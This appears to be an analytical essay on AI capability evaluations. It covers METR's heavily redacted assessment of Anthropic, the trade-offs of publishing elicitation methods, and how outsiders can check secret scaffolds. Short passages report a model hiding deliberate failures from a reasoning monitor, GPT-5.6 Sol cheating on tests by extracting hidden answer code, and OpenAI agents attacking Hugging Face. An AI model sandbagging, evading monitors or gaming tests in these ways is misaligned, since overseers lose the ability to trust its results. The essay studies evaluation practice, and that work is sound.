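METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

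METR could still publish quite a lot:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.
- On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before.
- AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup by October 2026, and faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
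- METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months.

The benchmark estimate is uncertain even without the redactions. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The redactions matter more for the finding about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't see what METR considered or why it was reassured that progress could continue. METR's view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers have much less information than METR, so they have good reason to be cautious about this finding.

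METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it all together.

The assessment still told the public something that Anthropic's own report had not. Brinsa recounts that the public version of Anthropic's August report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded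 the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. From the public version, she judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, finding it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

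Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its best estimate was below 2. But protecting trade secrets is a poor explanation for not admitting that the figure might be higher, because admitting it would have given rivals no information about how to speed up their own research.

### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day METR published. He said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

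McCandlish gave two reasons for not revealing exactly what was driving the speedup. The information was "commercially sensitive", and it might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made it harder for others to check METR's work. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

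The roadmap argument is reasonable for this kind of evidence. If Anthropic had found a way of using AI that doubled the pace of its research, other developers would have strong reason to copy it. But Anthropic's commercial stakes were also unusually high, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month in what could be the largest such sale ever.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report. He also suggested that Congress should demand the full version. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence without necessarily giving it to Anthropic's competitors, so it would be a better response to the roadmap argument than full publication.

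### How much of this applies to elicitation?

The evidence Anthropic removed was about how fast its research was going and why, not about elicitation methods. The case therefore doesn't show that Anthropic hides powerful ways of testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

Elicitation methods raise the same conflict between a developer's wish for secrecy and an evaluator's need to show its evidence. Reuters reports that developers' most valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge risk. That applies to a private scaffold or a training method that brings out a dangerous ability, as it did to Anthropic's research data. The same bargain could also work here. A developer could let an evaluator study its elicitation in detail, redact the details from the public report, and allow the evaluator to say how much its conclusions depended on them.

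The roadmap argument is weaker for most elicitation than for evidence about what makes research faster, which could help a rival with every model it builds. A scaffold for hacking tests might improve one kind of product, and knowing the number of attempts wouldn't improve any. The argument is about equally strong only when the elicitation involves a new training method that would also make the released model better.

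Outsiders also have more ways to check a claim about elicitation than a claim about how much AI sped up Anthropic's research. Once a developer releases a model, other people can test it and may get a higher score, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its research programme.

Redactions have mattered much less in some other reviews. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR said the public report left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but that none of these omissions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR said much the same about the redactions in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. The heavy redactions of November 2026 may therefore be unusual, perhaps because the subject was so close to Anthropic's most valuable secrets.

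### Why outsiders can't easily tell the reasons apart

Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes its model twice as likely to complete a difficult cyberattack and much better at programming, but leaves the method out of its model report. Publishing it would help competitors win customers and build dangerous models sooner, and would help anyone with an open-weight model create a better hacking tool. A developer would leave the method out whether it cared only about profit or only about safety, so readers can't infer its motive from the omission.

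Anthropic's explanation to METR fits both the commercial and the safety motive, since information that could "accelerate other AI developers" is valuable to competitors and also dangerous if faster progress is dangerous. McCandlish openly gave both reasons. Readers can't tell whether one reason alone would have been enough, and people at Anthropic may not know either. A developer also has an incentive to emphasise safety, because it sounds better than profit and outsiders can't easily refute a safety claim without seeing the material.

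A reviewer who has seen the redacted material can at least check the developer's stated reason for withholding it. METR did this for the report on Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would have described the public safety redaction as also protecting operational security.

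METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, because publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better. It thought Anthropic could reveal some of the information in one passage with little harm. This is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic had not passed off commercial secrets as safety precautions. But there were only five redactions, from a company that had chosen to let METR check, and even an accurate reason for a redaction may not have been the real motive.

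A developer's other choices can provide some evidence of its motive. If it fears only misuse, it should be willing to share a dangerous test with other responsible developers. If it fears that rivals will go faster, it should be willing to show its methods to a regulator that doesn't build models. Refusing to show the regulator would suggest another motive, such as fear of criticism or leaks. Neither safety nor competition convincingly explains withholding the token limit and the number of attempts.

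An evaluator that disagrees with a redaction may hesitate to say so, because it needs the developer's cooperation for its next investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, faced this problem when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the non-public information it redacted. But they said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

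Anthropic's newer terms give METR more freedom to object to redactions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, under an arrangement separate from the November assessment. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. But the model's architecture remains off limits, and evaluators with the lowest level of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

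## Would publishing the methods help safety or harm it?

A developer that keeps its elicitation methods secret to protect its profits may still benefit everyone else if publishing them would help attackers more than evaluators. Stein-Perlman thought sharing such methods seemed fine for safety, but he gave no argument.

### The case for sharing

The strongest argument he could have given makes four claims. This is a reconstruction, and he might not accept all of it.

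- Evaluators would underestimate fewer models. If one developer finds a way to double a model's score on hacking tests, everyone else who tests models needs to know.
- Weaker developers would test better. A developer that lacked good methods could copy a rival's.
- Evaluators would waste less effort. At present, one team may spend weeks reading transcripts to find a problem that another team has already fixed.
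- Misusers would gain little. Once a model is public, many people try to get more out of it, and they would find the same techniques without help.

The last claim seems to undermine the first. If users will find a technique anyway, evaluators probably will too, without anyone publishing it. The argument for publishing works only if evaluators would otherwise find it too late. This is plausible, because testing before a release has a deadline, while users can keep trying for years. A published technique lets evaluators start with what users of earlier models took months to learn.

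If evaluators avoid duplicating work by all adopting one published scaffold, they might all miss the same ability, because two scaffolds with the same overall score can solve different tasks. METR wants a second team to try to beat the first team's score, which works best if the second team has some ideas of its own.

### Christiano's argument

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the fullest defence of a related view, that telling people what models can and can't do makes AI safer overall, even if it also attracts more investment in AI. Christiano had earlier encouraged the group that became METR to test for dangerous capabilities.

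His claim is narrower than Stein-Perlman's. It covers test tasks, results, and descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. It covers improvements to agents only if they are small and hard to separate from the results, so it would not cover a powerful new scaffold or a new training method.

Christiano thinks the main benefit is that fewer people would be taken by surprise. Developers who underestimate their models may spend too little on security. Even careful ones may make mistakes, such as assuming a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He believes that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

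The main downside of publishing is that it speeds up AI progress. Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times larger than this harm. He reasons that the people building AI already know their models well and are working as fast as they can, so published information mostly helps everyone else. He also thinks people would discover most general tricks anyway. Several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model.

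That example only partly supports the claim that misusers would gain little. Christiano adds that the trick didn't spread widely at first, because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. A few people can know a technique long before most potential misusers do, and publishing it shortens that delay.

Christiano also argues that faster progress on agents may do less harm than it seems. If companies neglect agents now, easy improvements will pile up like "dry tinder", and someone may make them all at once when models are more dangerous. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it down by half a day later, when AI is very powerful and a day is worth about twice as much. The harm and the benefit would then cancel out. He considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days a reasonable estimate of the later slowdown, so the net effect could range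 from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8. He was ambivalent about the overall effect and advised against speeding up agents on purpose.

This part of the argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. Agents such as Codex and Claude Code have become major products, so companies no longer neglect them. Christiano also expected agents to be fairly safe because they would work in steps that people could read and approve. Developers have since built much of this ability into the models through post-training, and Astra can hide deliberate failures from a monitor that reads its reasoning. But his main argument, that it is dangerous to underestimate models, doesn't depend on either point.

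### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta and Google each published part of what was needed to show that a test score badly underestimated what AI models could do. Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. The models did poorly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their current state.

One group of tests involved buffer overflows, which happen when a program copies in more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites nearby memory. The model had to find an input that would cause an overflow and make the program print a score it could not normally print. Meta's prompt gave the model the whole program and required an immediate answer. The model couldn't reason in writing first, run the program or correct a mistake.

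Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a way to run Python scripts, and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. The model could reason at length and take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the scaffold automatically checked whether each attempt had worked.

GPT-4 Turbo was the model that went from 5% to 100%. These are average scores that include half marks for partial solutions, so the original 5% doesn't mean the model fully solved one test in twenty. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt, which helps separate the effect of the scaffold from that of repeated attempts.

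| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |

The scaffold accounted for most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement. Repeated attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 50%.

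The two weaker models gained much less. They had trouble using several tools in sequence, and the prompt also held them back because it omitted the fact that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence with this information, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%. METR would probably call the original result a spurious failure.

The improvement on a harder group of tests was smaller than it first appeared. The best score rose from 24% to 76%, but some of the tests had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended, and Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that makes memory errors easier to detect. After they removed the easy solution and used the tool with both methods, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with Meta's prompt and 55% with Naptime, given 20 attempts each.

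Naptime showed that Meta's tests had missed much of what the models could do, but not that the models were dangerous. The code in every test contained a security flaw, whereas security researchers spend much of their time working out where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools would have to improve substantially before they made much difference to a security researcher's daily work.

Google could find the problem because Meta had published its tests. Google then published its scores, five design principles and a transcript of a successful run, so Meta could see what its method lacked.

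### What Meta did with the method

About a month later, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported Meta's tests of its open-weight Llama 3 models. To test whether the models could find and exploit software flaws, the researchers again asked for an answer without providing tools or a scaffold. They acknowledged that Naptime had shown how to get better results, but left those methods to future work.

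Stein-Perlman's summary that Meta still did no elicitation is right for the tests that Naptime had improved, but slightly too harsh overall. Wan and colleagues used a helpful-only model to test whether Llama 3 could trick people into compromising their own security. They also let the model run commands and respond to the results in a simulated ransomware attack, though they didn't try chain-of-thought or other advanced prompting in that test and accepted that skilled misusers might do better.

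Llama 3's results made this omission more serious. Its largest version did 22% better than GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's software exploitation tests. Naptime had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 100% on one group of those tests, so it might have raised Llama 3's score a great deal too, if Llama 3 was good enough at using tools. Meta didn't test this before releasing the weights.

A month may have been too short for Meta to rebuild its tests. But Meta had the knowledge it needed, because the basic techniques were already public. Glazunov and Brand cite research from 2021 and 2022 on letting models reason before they answer. The case therefore counts against the claim that weaker developers would test better if stronger ones published their methods. A developer must also want to know how capable its model is, or be required to find out.

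Publication can still put pressure on a developer that would rather not look for dangerous capabilities, because outsiders can ask why it ignored a well-known method. If the best methods were public, regulators could also more easily hold companies that signed the EU's code to its standard of state-of-the-art elicitation.

Meta's testing was much better by 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes tests meant to measure the model's capabilities under "maximum elicitation". For hacking tests, Meta gave a helpful-only version of the model a command line and Python, allowed repeated attempts, and compared scores at different token budgets. The model solved 92.9% of Cybench's 40 professional-level hacking challenges on the first attempt and 97.0% within ten attempts. Naptime may not have influenced this change, since other developers had adopted similar methods by then.

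Meta may still have missed an easy improvement. In CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, Muse Spark 1.1 rarely used a debugger, one of Naptime's main tools. It succeeded in 73% of the runs where it used one, compared with 57% of the runs where it didn't. The model may have used the debugger on easier tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that the tool helped, but it would have taken little effort to prompt the model to use it more often.

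### Would publication speed up AI?

A method that gets more out of one model often works on the next, so elicitation research can also make AI more capable. This worry came up in a debate on the online forum LessWrong about whether models have an "overhang", meaning abilities that nobody has yet brought out. The opening post argued that they do, because companies rush to build the next model instead of studying the last one. A model might then pass a capability threshold long before tests reveal it. But the post also noted that research on the overhang would improve AI.

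One participant said evaluators such as METR face a dilemma, because weak elicitation makes their results falsely reassuring, while publishing strong elicitation methods helps everyone build more capable AI.

Other participants thought the overhang was small. They argued that developers already bring out much of a model's ability through reinforcement learning, leaving outsiders little to add. One said METR had gained less from its work on scaffolds than it could have by waiting six months for better post-training.

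If the overhang is large, published techniques may help evaluators a lot but also speed up AI a lot, while if it is small they will do little of either. Its size therefore doesn't settle whether publication is wise. Who already has the technique matters more. Companies that sell coding agents spend much more on scaffolds than evaluators do, so they would probably learn little from an evaluator's scaffold. A leading developer's private method could teach its rivals much more, which is why Anthropic's roadmap argument can't be dismissed.

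Companies have less reason to improve models at tasks that few customers will pay for. One participant in the debate pointed out that developers had put far more effort into making models good at programming than at running a simulated shop. Developers have probably also put little effort into some dangerous biology tasks, so easy improvements may remain. Another participant thought a decent amount of effort could make models much more useful for biological weapons. In such areas, a new technique could be especially valuable to evaluators but also especially dangerous if misused.

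A developer could publish the result and keep the method secret. One participant imagined discovering that an old model would explain how to make a new biological weapon if someone prompted it in a strange way. The participant thought policymakers should hear about this but the prompt should stay secret. The warning would still be useful, although other evaluators couldn't check it without seeing the prompt.

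### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a method is riskier when people already have a model's weights, because the developer can no longer add safeguards. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains why testing before release can't fully solve this problem.

A developer can estimate what a particular group of attackers could do by hiring testers who are more capable than the attackers. The essay's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model and are probably each more skilled than them. But no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods after the tests end.

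A developer can repeat its tests as methods improve and respond if the model has become too dangerous, but it can do little about the results once the weights are public or stolen.

The essay also offers a partial reply. When researchers publish better methods, a developer's testers can read them too, so they can keep up with lone terrorists. This helps with models that the developer hasn't released yet. A technique published in March could help it decide whether to release a model's weights in June, but one published in September could not. Many capable open-weight models are already available, so any powerful new technique will come too late for some of them.

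How much harm publishing a method does depends on what else misusers can get. A technique that improves an old model adds little danger if a newer open-weight model is already better without it. It also adds little if misusers would soon have found it themselves. The case against publishing is strongest for a method that greatly improves the best open-weight models and that outsiders would otherwise take years to discover. OpenAI's paper on malicious fine-tuning carried little of this danger because it didn't include the training system.

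Secrecy also makes it harder to know when to repeat a test. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risks, asked researchers to study which advances in prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning should lead developers to retest models already in use, and how to recognise such advances. If a developer keeps an advance completely secret, nobody else will know that their old results are out of date. The developer could at least announce that a new training method had raised its hacking scores by 20 points. Other developers could then increase their safety margins without learning how the method works.

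### When publication helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a general way to judge whether publishing research will increase misuse. It considers whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, whether each could use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily that defence could spread. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone".

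A software flaw is often safe to publish once the company responsible has had time to respond, because the company can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the shape of its master key. The only complete solution was to replace the building's master-key system, which nobody could do remotely.

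Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the weaknesses AI exploits are often hard to fix, like flaws in physical locks, whereas software can be patched more easily. For example, criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and society can't easily stop people from trusting familiar voices. They tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They considered only deliberate misuse and defences against it, not the wider benefits of open science.

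They wrote before dangerous-capability evaluations were common, but their questions apply well to elicitation. A closed model is like a website, because the developer can change the safeguards on its own servers for every user at once. An open-weight model is more like the locks, because copies exist all over the world and nobody can update them all. The same published technique could therefore help defenders of closed models and make open-weight models more dangerous.

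Whether publishing helps safety also depends on the field. A scaffold that finds software flaws helps people fix them, which was why Project Zero wanted one. Knowledge of a biological attack is much harder to turn into a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against.

A developer might defend publishing a technique by arguing that misusers would find it anyway. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this is a good argument if the misusers could discover the technique themselves. But they reject the similar argument that another researcher would soon publish it, because every researcher could use the same excuse. They think each researcher should instead consider which decision the whole field should make.

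A developer can also choose how much detail to publish. A new idea mostly helps people who are skilled enough to apply it, while finished code helps less skilled people too. METR or UK AISI could probably rebuild a hacking scaffold from a good description, but many amateur criminals could not. Withholding the code offers less protection than it did in 2020, because AI models can now do much of the programming.

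### Which methods are safe to publish?

Whether Stein-Perlman's claim is true depends on the kind of technique.

| Type | Main benefit for safety | Main danger | Is it safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test settings | Readers can recognise a weak test | Almost none | Yes |
| General prompts and scaffolds | Other evaluators can use them immediately | A large advance could help hackers and rivals | Usually |
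| General training methods | Developers can test open-weight models more thoroughly | Rivals speed up, and people can improve released or stolen models | Often not |
| Domain-specific training data | Evaluators can test more thoroughly in that subject | Misusers can train a model on it | Not in biology, sometimes in hacking |
| Ways of removing refusals | Small | Misusers can get past safeguards | Not in usable detail |

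Disclosing test settings helps readers of model reports much more than it helps attackers. An attacker might learn from a report that a larger token budget improves hacking results, but anyone who can pay for the tokens can discover this. Readers can't work out which settings the developer used unless the developer discloses them.

Publishing most general prompts and scaffolds would also help safety more than harm it. Good scaffolds are already on sale, and METR's comparisons suggest that public ones perform about as well as commercial ones. Another ordinary scaffold would therefore help attackers little, while a description of it would let other evaluators check the developer's results.

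A scaffold that made models far better at hacking would be an exception. The developer could first share it with evaluators, other developers and people who maintain important software, and publish it more widely later. The delay would be useful if these groups used it to retest closed models, strengthen safeguards and fix software flaws. It would do little about open-weight models, so the developer should also check how much the scaffold improves the best open-weight models before publishing.

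**General training methods** can affect capabilities much more, as OpenAI's post-training did in METR's GPT-4 experiment. Most outside evaluators receive a finished model and can't use a new training method unless the developer lets them retrain it. Rivals can use the method on their own models, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can use it on an open-weight model. Publishing the method would therefore often help those groups more than it would help evaluators.

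The main exception is testing before an open-weight release, which should include the best available training. A company with a powerful private method could run that test for another developer, or share the method with a government institute that could run it. Publishing small improvements to well-known training methods is less of a concern, since most people who could use them could also find them.

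Publishing detailed biological training data that would help someone make a weapon could harm safety. Experts may need months to assemble such data, so an ordinary misuser couldn't easily produce it independently. Once published, it could improve many open-weight models, and some people could learn from it without using a model. Evaluators can still work together on tests that need the data, but only under strict controls.

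The danger of publishing data for hacking tests varies more. Worked solutions to old public exercises add little danger, because people studying computer security already use similar material. Working attacks on unfixed flaws are more dangerous, so the people responsible for the software should receive them first, as they would if a human researcher had found the flaws.

The claim fails for usable instructions on removing a model's refusals, mainly because publishing them would do little for safety. A developer can usually make its own helpful-only model, so it doesn't need another company's instructions. For jailbreaks of closed models, it is enough to follow the Canadian institute's approach of giving the developer the details and the public a general description. Outside evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a developer can give them one without explaining how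 it was made.

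## How can outsiders check a method they cannot see?

A developer may have good reasons to keep a powerful scaffold or training method secret, but its model's low test scores are not very reassuring if outsiders can't tell how hard the developer tried to elicit dangerous capabilities. The developer can still offer evidence by comparing its method with a public one, showing the method to a reviewer in confidence, making specific statements about what it did, or giving evaluators enough access to do their own elicitation.

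### Comparing a secret method with a public one

Stein-Perlman suggested that developers that don't share their scaffolds could also run the same model with the most powerful relevant open-source scaffold and compare the results. Alternatively, they could run the model with their own scaffold on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, where other people's scores provide a baseline.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking exercises with the best public scaffold and 55 with the developer's secret one. If the developer publishes both scores but keeps its code private, readers learn that the secret scaffold works better than the public one. They still can't tell the most exercises the model could solve with any scaffold, because a limit of either 60 or 95 would fit the two scores.

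A lead is also harder to distinguish from luck when there are fewer exercises. With 100 exercises, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would vary by chance) is about 7 points, so a 15-point lead is probably real. With 40 exercises, the number in Cybench, the standard error is about 11 points, and the same lead could easily be luck.

The developer could make the comparison more useful by listing which exercises each scaffold solved. If the public scaffold solved 10 that the secret one missed, the model can solve at least 65 of the 100, and the developer's own score of 55 is too low. Some of those 10 might be lucky successes, so the developer should run them again. None of this would reveal how the secret scaffold works.

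A developer could also make its own scaffold look better by setting up the public one carelessly or by giving its own more attempts. It should use the same token budget and number of attempts for both. After the release, other people can rerun the public half of the comparison, though usually without the helpful-only model.

Cheating can also distort the comparison. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon, this time at a 50% success rate, at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It also believes a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so part of a secret scaffold's 15-point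 lead might come from extra cheating. The developer should say how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

A general benchmark such as SWE-bench gives weaker evidence, because a scaffold that is good at repairing software may be poor at other work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but METR thought they were reasonably comparable. A developer that relied on its best commercial scaffold could therefore underestimate its model, and would find out only by comparing scaffolds on the dangerous tasks.

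The test also works better for scaffolds than for training methods. Anyone with access to a closed model can connect it to a public scaffold, but usually only the developer can retrain it freely, so there may be no public result to compare with for training methods.

### Showing the method to a reviewer

A developer can let an outside reviewer study its method under a nondisclosure agreement. This could also earn the developer credit under STREAM's exception for sensitive details. METR reviewed OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss and later published an unusually full account.

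OpenAI gave METR three things to read:

- an early draft of OpenAI's paper, with preliminary results
- a detailed description of the training data and the tasks
- transcripts of a retrained model taking the tests

The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model, rather than gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. The other reviewers were SecureBio and Daniel Kang, another outside safety expert.

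OpenAI kept the review narrow. It wanted recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve the elicitation or add tests, and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what an attacker could do with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

METR made 17 recommendations and later checked which ones OpenAI had followed.

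| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 was close to the High threshold and had already beaten the experts in three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the fourth, so a weak method could have mattered more on this test than on any other. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on more similar material, and OpenAI added protocols into which o3 had inserted mistakes. OpenAI also fixed problems in an earlier version of the test that had made scores too high. A reviewer who had seen only the final scores would have found it much harder to suggest the extra training.

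METR was fairly generous in judging whether OpenAI had implemented its recommendations. It had asked for graphs showing how the biology and cybersecurity scores rose as the model used more computing power during the tests. OpenAI says it added graphs for both subjects. METR found them for only one test in the published paper, but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

The two organisations' totals also differ. METR says OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8. The ninth is almost certainly the request for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High, which METR classed as partly addressed and OpenAI's model card lists as implemented.

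The model card also contains a nine, but it refers to something different. By OpenAI's count, all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other reviewers made only 5. But METR marked only 6 as urgent, so the others would have had to make 6 urgent ones, more than their total. OpenAI must have merged, split or labelled some recommendations differently.

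OpenAI turned down one urgent suggestion about elicitation, to use best-of-N in all the tests. It had already done some experiments with best-of-N and expected little from a full rerun. It may well have been right, but a reviewer who recommends a stronger method cannot make the developer try it.

The disagreement about criteria is more serious than the difference of one in the totals. METR asked, for example, which expert scores a model would have to beat before OpenAI called it High. OpenAI first said it made a holistic judgment from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them, or how it had registered them in advance. METR could therefore say that the elicitation had improved, but not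 how much room for error there was between the model's scores and the threshold.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's public summary. METR had described differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version, to show how OpenAI had responded to its request for criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential. METR agreed and says its conclusions stayed the same. But comparing the two versions would have provided some of the best evidence of what the review achieved, and readers now have only METR's description.

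### What a review can miss

METR's work on gpt-oss was what the industry calls a methodology review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes it as one of three ways for outsiders to confirm a developer's own tests:

- In replication, they run the tests again. This can reveal errors in the code or the scoring, but it may be impossible if the method depends on secrets that the company can't safely share.
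- In a methodology review, they examine how the developer designed the tests. This can reveal a poor choice of method, but not a mistake that appears only when someone runs it.
- In a holistic review, they check whether the results support the developer's conclusion. They work mostly from documents, which describe what the developer meant to do and may not match what happened.

Replication is the best way to catch a bug that makes the model fail, but it is also the hardest to arrange when the developer won't share the scaffold's code. Transcripts help because they can show that something went wrong without revealing the code.

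Outsiders can also test what a secret training method produces without learning how it works. SecureBio tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss without needing OpenAI's training system. It found that the model generally did better than an ordinary version of DeepSeek's R1 but remained below o3. These results were evidence about the fine-tuned model, but they couldn't show whether different training would have made it more dangerous.

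The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, advises them to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That advice is sensible for model weights but harder to apply to elicitation, because a reviewer often can't know in advance which detail will reveal a weakness. In METR's review of gpt-oss, one useful detail was the mix of subjects in the training data.

### Whether the reviewer can publish bad news

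A confidential review is much less useful to the public if the developer can suppress an unfavourable result. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

METR had more freedom in a study of four companies in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact their own non-public information, but they had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of that information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings, readers would not know. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible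 nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions.

The terms have not improved steadily. In June 2026, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic's heavy redactions in November 2026 show that even reviewers who can publish their conclusions may have to leave out much of the evidence.

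Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as it later did with its report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. All five deal with sabotage, misalignment or automated AI research, so they cannot replace checking how a developer elicits help with hacking or biological weapons.

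Money could also affect a reviewer's independence. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. Free tokens can be valuable. When thieves stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free.

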